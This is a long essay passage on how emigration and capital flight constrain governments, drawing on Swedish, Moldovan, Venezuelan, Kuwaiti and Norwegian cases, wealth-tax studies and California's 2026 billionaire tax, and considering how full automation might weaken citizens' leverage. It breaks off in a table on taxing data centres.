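Emigration does not always weaken the people who stay. About 1.3 million Swedes left between 1860 and 1920, a quarter of the average population over that period, and most went to the United States. During the same period Sweden developed strong trade unions and a Social Democratic Party that governed for most of the twentieth century. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2018), Karadja and Prawitz asked whether emigration helped cause these developments.

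Karadja and Prawitz used frosts to separate the effect of emigration on local politics from the effect of politics on emigration, since people may have left some places because local politics there was bad. Between 1864 and 1867, unusual frosts during the growing season ruined harvests in many parts of Sweden. Farmers near Gothenburg or Malmö, the two main emigration ports, could reach a ship more cheaply than farmers inland, so a frost near a port should have pushed more people to emigrate than an equally severe frost far away. They used only this extra push to estimate the effect of emigration, after accounting for the separate effects of frost and of distance to a port.

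The effect lasted for decades because early emigrants helped others to follow. Up to half of later emigrants travelled on tickets that someone in America had paid for. Total emigration up to 1920 was 14 per cent higher in municipalities where the combined measure of frost and closeness to a port was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between places).

These municipalities also became more politically active. From 1900 onwards, more of their people belonged to unions or the Social Democratic Party, and more joined the general strike of 1909, which involved 300,000 workers nationally. In elections between 1911 and 1921, turnout was higher and the left won a larger share of the vote. Their councils also spent more per head on welfare, even under the voting rules before 1919, which favoured the rich. Karadja and Prawitz note in an earlier draft that in 1918 a wealthy resident could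 have up to 40 votes in local elections. The higher spending before 1919 therefore looks more like a concession by the people in charge than a victory for poor voters.

Karadja and Prawitz think the option to emigrate strengthened workers' bargaining position. Employers could sack, evict and blacklist anyone who joined a union, but a worker with a brother in Minnesota could join him there. In 1906 the main employer in the town of Ljusne, who owned all the buildings there, dismissed the leaders of the local Social Democratic club and threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers emigrated. Newspapers across the country covered the story, which badly damaged the owner's reputation.

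Swedish landowners feared that emigration would leave them short of labour, and others in the elite feared a shortage of conscripts. The government appointed a commission to find ways of stopping emigration, and in 1913 its 21-volume report recommended reforms that would make ordinary people want to stay, not closing the border. Of the cases considered so far, this comes closest to what Turgot predicted, and it happened in a country where employers and the army badly wanted to keep the people who were leaving.

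Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The effect on the labour movement remains even on the extreme assumption that none of the emigrants would have joined it, so it does not come only from a change in who stayed. American ideas probably played little part either, because free churches and temperance lodges had much stronger links with America but did not gain members in the same places.

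But the whole result is in dispute. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a comment with the same main title, argues that frosts near ports could have affected politics in other ways, such as through migration within Sweden, and that errors in the emigration records bias the estimates. The abstract of the published comment, in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), makes the stronger claim that the findings do not hold up with more suitable control variables, a sounder statistical test or a better measure of emigration. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, had replied to an earlier version that his argument about measurement error contradicts the results of his own test. Until this dispute is settled, the Swedish study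 is better treated as a careful argument that emigration can strengthen workers than as proof that it did so in Sweden.

### What emigrants send home

Emigration seems to have affected politics in Moldova mainly by spreading ideas. Large numbers of Moldovans began to work abroad in the late 1990s, some in Western Europe and some in Russia. Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues compared the effects of these two migrations in *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (2017). Both groups left home and sent back money, but only those in the West lived in well-established democracies. If contact with democracy changes opinions at home, communities with many emigrants in the West should vote differently from those with many in Russia.

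Using community and individual data, Barsbai and colleagues found that emigration strongly affected elections over the following decade and contributed to the fall of the last Communist government in Europe. In July 2009 the Communists won 48 of the 101 seats in parliament and lost power to a coalition of opposition parties, so even a modest shift in votes could have decided the result. The comparison between destinations is convincing because it rules out many effects common to all emigration. It is less clear to what extent people who went to work in the West already preferred it and came from communities that shared their views.

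Emigration can also weaken pressure for change in a democracy. Karadja and Prawitz cite research by Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri, who found that emigration from Italy during the recession that began in 2008 held back political change there.

Money from relatives abroad can free a family from dependence on a local employer or official, but it can also make bad government easier to bear. In Cuba, according to Freeman, it has widened the gap between families with relatives abroad, who have foreign currency and often a small business, and the many families that have neither. Families without relatives abroad have more reason to protest but less money to support themselves if they do.

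### Protest and votes after automation

An emigrant does not have to be a useful worker to have any of these effects. Neighbours would learn as much about discontent from empty flats even if the former occupants had not worked for years. A critic who moved abroad would still be missing from the opposition, and she could still phone home and describe how elections work in her new country.

Some of these effects would be weaker under full automation. In Sweden, employers and politicians had reason to give way because they needed workers and soldiers. If machines had done the work, it would have continued even if the men of Ljusne had left. The possibility of emigrating might still have made them braver, because someone who can leave the country risks less by joining an illegal union or a banned party. But what they achieved would have depended on what other pressure they could put on the government.

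Emigration and protest together put pressure on East Germany's government, and automation would affect both. Departures would no longer close hospitals or stop trains, and crowds might frighten officials less. On 9 October 1989 the authorities had thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen ready in Leipzig, but held them back when 70,000 people turned up. Officials had to consider whether these men would obey an order to shoot at their neighbours. A government that policed its streets with machines might have no such doubts, and if an exodus then brought more people out to protest, they would put much less pressure on it.

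Emigration, by contrast, would probably work better as a safety valve for dissent once the economy no longer needed people. East Germany made people fight for permission to leave partly because it needed its workers, which taught them that defiance worked. A government that no longer needed their work could let every critic leave on request, as Cuba does, without the labor shortages that leave Cuba with unpicked crops and understaffed hospitals. It would have reason to do so only if it still feared its critics, since a government safe from both revolt and electoral defeat could ignore them wherever they lived.

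After full automation, emigrants might have less money to send home. Most of what they send now comes from wages, and it would instead have to come from property or from payments by their new country. Emigrants could still easily share ideas with people at home, but those ideas would change a government only where people could act on them. In Moldova, voters who had heard from relatives in the West could remove the Communists because officials counted the votes and the losing party left office.

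## Emigration from states that live on oil

Several governments live mainly on oil. In these rentier states, a small workforce in the oilfields earns most of the government's revenue and everyone else adds little to it, which makes them the nearest existing comparison to a government after full automation. Some of them have lost millions of people, and others depend on foreigners who come and go.

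### Why oil money weakens a threat to leave

Clark and colleagues adapted their game to taxation. A citizen has invested in a country, and the government raises her tax rate. If she moves her investment elsewhere, the government collects the high rate for one more year and then nothing. If it goes back to the low rate, it collects less each year but keeps collecting. It does better with the low rate if

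δ ≥ 1 − τL/τH

Here τL and τH are the low and high tax rates, and δ is how much the government values a sum due next year compared with the same sum now. With rates of 20 and 50 per cent, δ must be at least 0.6. A government that expects to lose power within months has a much lower δ, so it charges the high rate even though she will leave.

Oil income does not appear in this formula. A government with a fixed yearly income from oil would receive it whether she stayed or left, so the threshold would still be 0.6. Clark and colleagues nevertheless argue that oil makes a government autonomous, because the government can raise money without bargaining with taxpayers. Their argument works if a government minds losing taxes less when it has other income.

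Suppose two governments each spend 100 a year. One gets 90 from taxes and 10 from oil, and the other gets 10 from taxes and 90 from oil. Each is considering jailing its critics, which it values at 10 for the silence but which would drive a third of its taxpayers abroad. The government that relies on taxes would lose 30, so it leaves the critics alone. The one that relies on oil would lose about 3, so it arrests them. In the original game's terms, L for the taxpayers who would leave is 3 in the first country and about 0.3 in the second.

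This is why Clark and colleagues think researchers should look at oil's share of government revenue rather than how much oil a country has. The United States produces several times as much oil as Kuwait, but its government gets most of its revenue from taxes.

They also expect oil to keep dictators in power without bringing down democracies. Rulers who need investment sometimes accept a parliament because investors would not otherwise trust their promises. A ruler with oil has less need to make such promises. In Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States, voters could already oversee public spending when large oil revenues arrived.

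### What Venezuela lost

About one in four Venezuelans has left the country, according to UNRIC's *Venezuela*, a UN information page. Most left after 2014, during a crisis in which the economy shrank by 80 per cent. R4V, a platform run by UN agencies and their partners, counted 6,978,009 Venezuelan refugees and migrants in Latin America and the Caribbean in August 2026. Noticiacla's *R4V* (2026) reports that 2.84 million of them were in Colombia and 1.63 million in Peru. Venezuelan campaigners put the worldwide total at 7.9 million (Runrun.es' *Cepaz* (2026)). The regional count relies mostly on host governments, some of which update their figures slowly, so it may still include people who have recently gone home.

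The departures that hurt the state most followed mass dismissals at PDVSA, the state oil company. In the winter of 2002–03, its managers and workers joined a strike intended to force President Hugo Chávez from office. He stayed in office and dismissed about 18,000 of them. Many of the engineers and managers found work abroad, and former PDVSA executives built up a company that became Colombia's largest private oil producer. Chávez needed their skills, but they had just used their position in the industry to try to remove him. Like Mayor Curley in Boston, he wanted to be rid of his opponents more than he wanted to keep what they produced.

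In 2007 he also told foreign oil companies to accept minority stakes in their projects or leave. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, taking with them their experience with Venezuela's extra-heavy oil. The Journal of Petroleum Technology dates the decline of the country's production from then.

Venezuela produced about 3 million barrels of oil a day when Chávez took office in 1999 and 2.7 million when he died in 2013. Under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, output fell below half a million in 2020, then recovered to just over a million in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela Oil Sector* (2026) lists corruption, mismanagement and American sanctions among the causes of the decline. Real Instituto Elcano's *Venezuela's oil* adds a lack of investment and skilled labour.

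It is hard to say how much of the fall came from the missing workers. Output roughly doubled after 2020 although few of them had come back, and part of this recovery came after the United States let the oil company Chevron resume operations and exports. This suggests that sanctions and a lack of money held production back more than a lack of labour did in those years. But the country was short of skilled workers, and the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, says the loss of skilled professionals is among the problems that will take billions of dollars to recover from.

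### How Maduro's government outlasted the exodus

Even after it shrank, the oil industry paid money directly to the government, which could spend it on soldiers, police and supporters. The state also sold boxes of subsidised food, and families that relied on them had reason to avoid trouble with the authorities. A UN fact-finding mission found that the authorities had used arbitrary detention, torture and sexual violence so widely that they amounted to crimes against humanity. Few emigrants had contributed much to the oil revenue that funded the government's control.

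Emigration also helped Maduro politically by reducing pressure from both opposition leaders and ordinary voters at home. Of the several million Venezuelan adults abroad, only about 69,000 were registered to vote in the presidential election of July 2024. More votes from abroad might have made no difference, since the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner even though tally sheets published by the opposition showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won by about two to one. In September, after a court had ordered González's arrest, the government let him fly to Spain, so Maduro got rid of a rival without having to imprison him.

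The opposition continued after González left. María Corina Machado, its most popular leader, stayed in hiding in Venezuela for more than a year. But Maduro was still in power at the end of 2025, more than ten years after the exodus began.

### The part emigration played in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Maduro and flew him out of the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the operation the culmination of months of pressure, including strikes on boats that American officials said were smuggling drugs. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez became acting president, and the people around Maduro kept their positions (Reuters, 2026, *Maduro is out but his top allies still hold power in Venezuela*). On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*).

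Emigration played at most an indirect part in Maduro's removal, which was not caused by a shortage of workers or taxpayers. President Trump had often accused him of sending criminals to the United States, so the arrival of hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans there probably made the US government, which did not want them, more hostile to him.

In December 2025 Trump ordered a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers. Khan (2026), in *EIA*, reported that it cut off Venezuela's exports and that crude piled up in storage tanks and ships until PDVSA had to cut output deeply. Maduro's government had managed for years without the quarter of the population that had emigrated, but it needed tankers to export its oil, and the blockade threatened its income within weeks.

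More people are now returning to Venezuela than leaving, according to Amy Pope, the head of the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM). *Venezuelan returns outpace departures for first time in a decade* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that she called this a significant change, and that it came in a year when two earthquakes killed 6,500 people. The shift appears to have begun before Maduro's removal. *Pela 1ª vez em uma década, mais venezuelanos voltam ao seu país* (Paredes, 2026) reports that people entering Venezuela made up 61 per cent of the movements IOM monitored at land borders between January and September 2026, eight percentage points more than in the same months of 2025. Entries were therefore already about 53 per cent of movements in those months of 2025, when Maduro was still in power.

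*Venezuela situation* (2026), by the UN refugee agency UNHCR, attributes the earlier returns partly to early signs of economic stability and partly to the policies of host countries. Crossings of the Darién jungle, the land route north from Colombia, fell from 302,000 in 2024 to just over 3,000 in 2025 as enforcement tightened. Some of those who went home may have had nowhere else to go. In a UNHCR survey in early 2026, reported by the Latin Times, 35 per cent of Venezuelans in six Latin American countries were open to returning, but only 9 per cent planned to do so within a year.

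Rodríguez and Machado have both asked emigrants to return. Machado returned to Venezuela in October and told them the country needed them. She has a good case, because rebuilding the oil industry and the earthquake zone takes skilled people. For the moment, Venezuelan engineers may have more bargaining power than they have had in twenty years. The same may not be true of pensioners or the unskilled, whom both politicians would also like as supporters but whom investors do not need.

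### Kuwait and its foreign workers

Most people who leave Kuwait, a monarchy of about five million, are foreigners. In the mid-2020s foreigners made up about two thirds of the population and roughly four fifths of the workforce. They built the roads, staffed the hospitals and cleaned the houses. Most employed Kuwaitis worked for the state. Citizens paid no personal income tax and received free health care and schooling, cheap electricity and help with housing.

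A foreigner in Kuwait can usually leave, but this rarely gives her leverage. Her residence permit depends on her job, and an employer who loses her can recruit a replacement from a country where wages are much lower. The state loses no income tax when she goes. In the game's terms, many foreigners have a credible exit threat against a government for which L is close to zero.

Kuwait was able to replace even a large and skilled group of residents. About 400,000 Palestinians lived there before Iraq invaded in August 1990, and many were teachers, engineers and officials. Most fled during the occupation or left under pressure after it, because Kuwaitis resented the Palestinian leadership's support for Iraq. The government kept most of them from coming back, and employers hired Egyptians and South Asians in their place.

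If all its foreign workers left at once, Kuwait would come to a halt within days. The workers can hardly organise such a threat themselves, but a government that sends many of them can make part of that threat on their behalf. In February 2018, after employers had killed or abused several Filipino maids, the Philippines banned its citizens from taking jobs in Kuwait. Three months later Kuwait signed an agreement that let domestic workers keep their passports and phones, and the Philippines lifted the ban.

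The same tactic worked less well five years later. After another killing in January 2023, the Philippines stopped sending first-time domestic workers, and Kuwait retaliated by refusing all new visas to Filipinos. The dispute lasted until 2024. Kuwait could recruit from other countries, while the Philippines needed the money its workers sent home.

Kuwait's ruling family could not easily replace Kuwaiti citizens as its own people, but few citizens would gain by leaving, since they would give up a state job and many of the benefits. Their departure would also save the treasury money. Yet the government has treated citizens generously for decades, which does not fit the simple prediction that rulers neglect people they do not need as workers.

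The most likely explanation is that rulers fear what discontented citizens could do at home. In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free basic food for more than a year. Officially, the gift marked national anniversaries, but it also came at a good time to keep people content. For many years, Kuwaitis could also press for benefits through an elected parliament that questioned ministers and sometimes forced them out.

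These protections have weakened. In May 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years. The government also began stripping citizenship from tens of thousands of people, most of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. It said it was correcting fraud and improper naturalisations. It also promised that the women would keep their benefits, so saving money can hardly have been its only aim. Still, a government that depended on these people's taxes would have had more reason to hesitate.

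Few people in Kuwait can therefore gain anything by threatening to leave. A foreign surgeon or petroleum engineer who is hard to replace can bargain over her own pay. But she has no reason to bargain for the cleaners where she works, and as a foreigner she would risk deportation if she did.

### The dispute over the resource curse

Two rentier states are too few to show whether oil in general makes governments less responsive. Political scientists have looked for a wider pattern called the political resource curse, the idea that income from oil and minerals favours authoritarian rule.

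In a 2001 study, Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for differences in income and religion. He suggested that oil let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with those of everything else that distinguishes oil states. Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as the nineteenth century for some countries. If oil harmed democracy, a country that came to rely more on oil should have become less democratic than it otherwise would have been. They found no such effect over the long run, and in some tests greater reliance on oil was associated with slightly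 more democracy.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen used Haber and Menaldo's own data in a 2014 reply to argue that the effect appeared only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, but then many governments nationalised their industries and began to collect it themselves. Andersen and Ross found that after this change, oil-rich dictatorships were less likely to become democracies.

 

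Their reply fits the theory of exit, because oil can make a government independent of its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But their reply also means that the evidence for the oil curse comes from a few decades in which the Soviet bloc collapsed and many countries without oil became democracies.

Venezuela fits neither side neatly. Oil dominated its exports from the 1920s, yet it became a democracy in 1958 and remained one for about forty years. Clark and colleagues expect oil to prevent democracy from emerging but not to undermine it afterwards, whereas Venezuela's democracy emerged despite the oil and later broke down under two presidents who controlled the oil money.

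These studies tested whether oil states were less democratic. None measured emigration or tested whether the governments of those states cared less about people leaving. The claim that oil weakens the threat of emigration is still an inference from the theory, supported by cases such as Venezuela and Kuwait.

### Norway had voters before it had oil

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, and by 1913 all adult men and women could vote. Companies found the first large oilfield in its waters in 1969. By then the country had strong parties and trade unions, an honest civil service and a welfare state. Politicians who wanted to spend the oil money had to answer to voters who could remove them.

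Norway chose to save most of its oil income. The state puts the income into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001 governments have followed a guideline of spending only about as much from the fund each year as it is expected to earn. The guideline does not legally bind parliament, and it has lasted because successive governments and their voters accepted it.

Clark and colleagues credit Norway's institutions for its success, but the country also never fully became a rentier state. Withdrawals from the country's oil fund cover between a fifth and a quarter of the government's budget, and taxes on people and businesses on the mainland cover most of the rest. A Norwegian government would still lose a great deal if its nurses and engineers emigrated. Norway's experience therefore cannot show whether democratic institutions alone would protect people if full automation ended the state's need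 for their work, because Norway has always had both the institutions and a need for workers.

### Where oil states differ from automated ones

Oil states still need some skilled people. Chávez could dismiss 18,000 PDVSA employees, but he could not pump as much oil without people like them, and Kuwait's hospitals would close without foreign nurses. Under full automation, machines could do this work too, and even surgeons and petroleum engineers would lose their bargaining power. A threat to leave would therefore probably achieve even less than it does in oil states.

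An oil state also has to sell its oil. Venezuela's government had little use for a million barrels a day that it could not ship, which is why the blockade hurt it so quickly. A large automated economy could make at home much of what its government wanted, and would depend less on foreign buyers. A small one might still have to import chips, machines or raw materials, and its suppliers could demand something in return.

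Many oil states also rely on foreign protection. Iraq conquered Kuwait in two days in 1990, and Kuwait needed an American-led coalition to drive the Iraqis out. An army of machines might let a rich state defend itself without allies, but a small state would still be vulnerable to a neighbour with more machines.

Foreign buyers and protectors can pressure a ruler in ways his own people cannot, but they do so for their own purposes. Since March 2026, the United States has allowed American companies to deal with PDVSA on condition that payments for its oil go into a US-controlled account. This gives Washington more power over Venezuela's government than the emigrants ever had, but ten months after Maduro's capture Venezuelans still had no date for an election.

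## Capital flight before and after automation

Capital flight is the movement of wealth out of a country to escape its taxes, policies or risks. Some rulers feared it long before automation. If full automation left governments relying mainly on taxes from capital, capital flight might be the only kind of exit that rulers still feared.

In the mid-eighteenth century, the French philosopher Montesquieu argued that kings were checked by the bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum of money in another city or country. Merchants could use these bills to hold "invisible wealth which could be sent everywhere without leaving any trace". A king who tried to seize it would find little and would damage trade. Montesquieu concluded that this had forced rulers to govern more wisely than they had intended.

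Adam Smith applied the idea to taxes. A landowner cannot hide his land or move it, so he is necessarily a citizen of the country where it lies, while the owner of "stock", Smith's word for capital, is "properly a citizen of the world". If officials pried into his affairs or taxed him heavily, he would take his stock elsewhere, and the work it had paid for would end. Governments therefore made do with loose estimates of what people owned.

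Hirschman collected these passages and came to a gloomier view. By 1978 capital was far more mobile, and he thought its owners often moved it when a government planned to tax the rich or share the gains from growth more equally. Even if the reform survived, their flight made it more expensive. The threat of flight, which had once kept kings from robbing merchants, could therefore also keep elected governments from building schools. Hirschman expected the largest countries to suffer least, because their capitalists had nowhere better to go. He thought owners there would try to influence public opinion instead.

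### Why governments defer to investors

Marxists and free-market economists have both argued that every government must keep investors content, whoever elected it, because jobs and tax revenue depend on private investment. In a 1988 article, the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined this claim, which they called the structural dependence of the state on capital. Their model only partly supported it. In the model, a government can tax profits heavily without reducing investment if owners can deduct what they invest, but investment falls when owners expect a tax that has not yet taken effect.

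Suppose an owner can buy a machine for 100 and get back 110 a year later. If profits are taxed at 50 per cent and she can deduct the purchase, the machine costs her 50 and she keeps 55, so she still earns 10 per cent. If there is no tax this year but she expects the same tax next year, the deduction is worth nothing when she buys the machine, so she pays 100, keeps 55 and loses money. A government planning to tax capital is therefore most vulnerable to capital flight between announcing the tax and introducing it. Even once the tax is in place, the deduction does less to keep an unusually profitable business that could operate anywhere, because the tax still takes half of its extra profit.

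In 1985, Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien asked why some taxpayers get a say in policy as well as a lower bill. A ruler who tries to tax movable property by force collects little, because the owners hide it or send it away. He collects more by offering them policies they want in exchange for payment, and the more easily their property moves, the more closely those policies must match their wishes. Bates and Lien used this argument to interpret English history, in which kings who wanted to tax movable goods bargained with parliaments.

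Clark and colleagues likewise count a citizen's future investment as a reason for a government to keep her. But in either theory, a peasant with no movable property has no part in the bargain and benefits only if the merchants happen to ask for something that also helps him.

### How mobility limits the tax rate

How much a government can raise from capital depends on how strongly owners respond to the tax. Let *t* be the tax rate on the income from capital, and suppose that the amount of capital that stays in the country is proportional to (1 − *t*)^*e*. The number *e* measures how readily capital leaves. Revenue is then proportional to

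R = t(1 − t)^e

A higher rate brings in more from the capital that stays but drives some of it away. To find where revenue peaks, differentiate with respect to *t*:

dR/dt = (1 − t)^(e − 1) × [1 − t(1 + e)]

This is zero when

t = 1 / (1 + e)

If capital is very mobile, with *e* = 3, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 25 per cent. At that rate, 42 per cent of the capital stays, and the government collects about 10.5 per cent of the income the capital would have earned had it all stayed. If capital is hard to move, with *e* = 0.25, revenue peaks at a rate of 80 per cent. Two thirds of the capital then stays, and the government collects 53.5 per cent of that original income, about five times as much.

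These rates are upper limits. A government that also cares about output would stop well short of them, because raising the rate near the peak drives away a lot of capital for very little extra revenue. Policy can also change *e*, which falls if other countries raise their taxes too or if a government charges people for leaving.

### Wealth taxes in Sweden and Denmark

A wealth tax applies each year to what someone owns, so even a low rate can take a large share of the income from it. A 1 per cent tax on an asset that earns 5 per cent takes a fifth of the income. In *Taxing Top Wealth* (2025), Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues used tax records from Sweden and Denmark to measure how many wealthy people such taxes drive abroad.

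Sweden charged 1.5 per cent a year on wealth above a threshold until it unexpectedly abolished the tax in 2007. Jakobsen and colleagues compared people who had been paying it with slightly less wealthy people who had not. After the repeal, the first group became about 30 per cent less likely to emigrate. But few of them had been emigrating, so the repeal had little effect on how many lived in Sweden. In the long run, raising a wealth tax by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. Two earlier Danish reforms gave similar results.

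If the assets earn 5 per cent, these figures imply an *e* of about 0.1, which would put the revenue-maximising tax at roughly 90 per cent of the income. That rate is unreliable because it assumes that people would respond to a huge tax as they did to a small one, and because it counts only those who leave. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that for each extra dollar the tax raises, the state loses 22 cents to migration and 54 cents to lower saving, avoidance and evasion by rich people who stay. If the two losses can simply be added, the state keeps about a quarter of the dollar.

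When a business owner who paid Sweden's wealth tax left the country, employment in the owner's firms fell by a third on average, mainly because some of them closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45 per cent of the firms that closed, and most of the workers suffered little lasting loss of pay. Across the economy, the migration caused by a one-percentage-point increase in the wealth tax reduced employment by 0.02 per cent.

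Sweden's tax exempted some kinds of shares, including those of people who owned more than a quarter of a private company, so many of the richest entrepreneurs had less reason to leave than they would have had under a broader tax.

Smith's point about secrecy is much weaker today. Swedish banks and registries reported people's assets directly to the tax office, which sent out returns with most of the figures already filled in. Very rich people still evaded the tax, but a modern merchant's wealth is much harder to hide than that of Montesquieu's merchant.

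### Norway's departures and its exit tax

Norway is a harder test because it raised several taxes on the rich at once. From 2022 it charged 1.1 per cent a year on wealth above about 20 million kroner ($2 million) and taxed dividends more heavily. According to Reuters' *Norway’s lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025), 261 residents with more than 10 million kroner left in 2022 and 254 in 2023, more than double the usual rate. Of the 400 richest Norwegians, 105 now live abroad or have passed wealth to relatives who do. Many chose Switzerland, where a tax treaty frees new arrivals from Norwegian tax at once, while emigrants to most other countries must wait three years.

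The wealth tax was probably not the only reason rich Norwegians left. Floris Zoutman, an economist quoted in The Local's *How Norway's wealth tax drove out the rich without breaking the bank* (2025), blames the general rise in taxes. Business owners often pay their wealth tax by taking dividends from their companies, so the tax rises hit them twice. Tax Journal's *Wealth tax the debate continues* notes that Switzerland also has a wealth tax but does not tax capital gains, and suggests that this exemption was the main attraction.

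Norway still collected more from its wealth tax. *Eierbeskatningen i 2025* (2025), from the conservative think tank Civita, puts the wealth tax on business assets at about 10.25 billion kroner in 2021 and 19.9 billion in 2024. The economist Marius Ring estimated the cost of the departures in a working paper, whose abstract appears in Heidelberger's *Norway’s Wealth Taxes Drive a Few Rich People Away* (2026). By his estimate, wealth tax revenue rose by 71.5 per cent between 2021 and 2024 and would have risen by 75 per cent without the departures, so emigration cost the state about a twentieth of the increase. Ring found that at most 100 people left because of the reforms, and that their firms kept investing.

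Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight*, expects much worse in the long run. She compared households worth more than 100 million kroner with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average tax rate hardly changed. The share of the richer group emigrating in a year rose from 0.2 per cent to more than 2 per cent, and the emigrants' firms lost 12.6 per cent of their revenue relative to others. In her model of the economy, these responses eventually reduced wealth tax revenue by more than 80 per cent but output by only 1.3 per cent.

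Much of the disagreement is about how long the extra departures last. A group that loses 2 per cent of its members every year, with nobody replacing them, shrinks by a third in twenty years. Blandhol's data end in 2022, the year of the rush, whereas Ring could see that the extra departures were mostly over by the end of 2023. His lower figure is the better guide to what has happened so far, but it is less useful for judging what would have happened if Norway had let people go on leaving cheaply.

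Norway has made leaving much more expensive for people with large gains in their shares. Its exit tax takes 37.8 per cent of unrealised gains above 3 million kroner. Emigrants used to escape the tax if they stayed abroad for five years without selling, but the government ended that rule in November 2022. In 2024 it also stopped them from postponing payment indefinitely.

Suppose a woman owns shares worth 200 million kroner, of which 150 million is gain. Norway counts shares at 80 per cent of their value, so her wealth tax is about 1.7 million a year. Her exit tax would be 55.6 million, or about 32 years of wealth tax. She would owe tax on the gain anyway if she sold the shares while living in Norway, but under the old rules she could have left and never paid it.

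The Local reports that departures have slowed since 2024. This fits Blandhol's model, in which a tax of 1 per cent on the value of a departing owner's firm reduces emigration enough to turn the reform's effect on output positive. But an exit tax does little to keep people who have not yet made any gains, and it can discourage them from building their companies in Norway. Some entrepreneurs have talked of starting theirs in neighbouring countries instead.

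In *Even Where They Still Exist, Wealth Taxes Are Costly*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that wealth taxes in Norway, Spain and Colombia have led to avoidance, disappointing revenue and capital flight. Norway did lose wealthy people, but its revenue grew, so it is a poor example of a self-defeating tax.

The owners may still get some of what they wanted. In June 2026 a government tax commission proposed lowering the wealth tax and easing the exit tax somewhat, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik vil skattekommisjonen endre skattene*. The commission wanted a settlement that could keep majority support in parliament, so we cannot tell how much the departures influenced it. Its members disagreed about the wealth tax more than anything else.

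### California's billionaires

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires' wealth. The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent after opponents spent $378 million (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

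The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026. Newspapers reported that a few billionaires, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, were moving businesses or homes out of the state shortly before that date. By the time of the campaign it was too late to avoid the tax by leaving, so those who remained had to rely on voice. They could afford to spend heavily on the campaign, and their side spent less than 40 cents for every $100 at stake. Hirschman had expected capitalists to use voice in countries too large to leave, and the residence date put California's billionaires in much the same position.

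*California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes how billionaires also put a rival measure, Proposition 42, on the same ballot. It passed narrowly. It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another popular vote can undo it.

The threat of exit still played a part in the argument. California relies heavily on income tax from the rich, and opponents warned that billionaires would take this money out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom called the tax a bad deal. Yet Californians extended a tax on high incomes, and ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income over $1 million and that Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners. Millionaires can leave those states too, but opponents spent far less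 there. Opponents' spending and the governor's opposition therefore look at least as important to the California result as the risk that billionaires would leave.

### When most revenue comes from capital

Under full automation, owners' threats to move their capital abroad would matter more because governments would have little else to tax. If taxes on capital supply a quarter of revenue, losing a tenth of the capital costs the government 2.5 per cent of its revenue. If they supply all of it, the same loss costs 10 per cent. Governments would then worry mostly about owners leaving.

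How easily rich residents could deprive a government of revenue by leaving depends on what it taxes. Norway's wealth tax is based on where the owner lives, so a factory owner who moves from Bergen to Lucerne stops paying it even if her factory stays behind. A tax on the factory's profits or electricity would still apply as long as the factory stayed. Governments that feared losing rich residents could rely more on taxes like these, which would work best on things that cannot move.

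Economists have long argued that workers bear much of the burden of taxes on mobile capital. If capital can leave and workers cannot, a tax drives capital out until wages have fallen enough to offset the tax. Once people earned no wages, the burden would fall instead on whatever else could not leave, such as land, sites with a good supply of electricity, and machinery already in place.

An automated economy would have a lot of capital that can't be moved, such as power plants and data centre buildings. But an AI company can copy its software to another country in hours, send its customers' requests to a data centre abroad, and move its chips by air. It can also build its next data centre elsewhere, and it threatens to do this more often than any of the others.

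### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern among oil and mining companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a mine, it can choose among several countries and demand low taxes. Once it has built the mine, it cannot leave without abandoning its investment, so the government can raise taxes. Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines in 1971, and Hugo Chávez took similar action against foreign oil companies in 2007. Companies know this can happen, so they ask for guarantees in advance or stay away.

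Data centres are captive too, but less so than mines, because chips wear out or become outdated within a few years. Suppose a building and its power supply cost $400 million and last twenty years, while the chips inside cost $600 million and last five. The centre earns $300 million a year. Ignoring interest and the equipment's resale value, the company needs $20 million a year to pay for the building and power supply and $120 million a year for the chips.

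| Stage | What the company must keep each year | Most the government can take each year |
|---|---|---|
| Before it builds | $140 million | $160 million |
| Building finished, chips due for replacement | $120 million | $180 million |
| New chips installed | Almost nothing | Almost $300 million, until the chips wear out |

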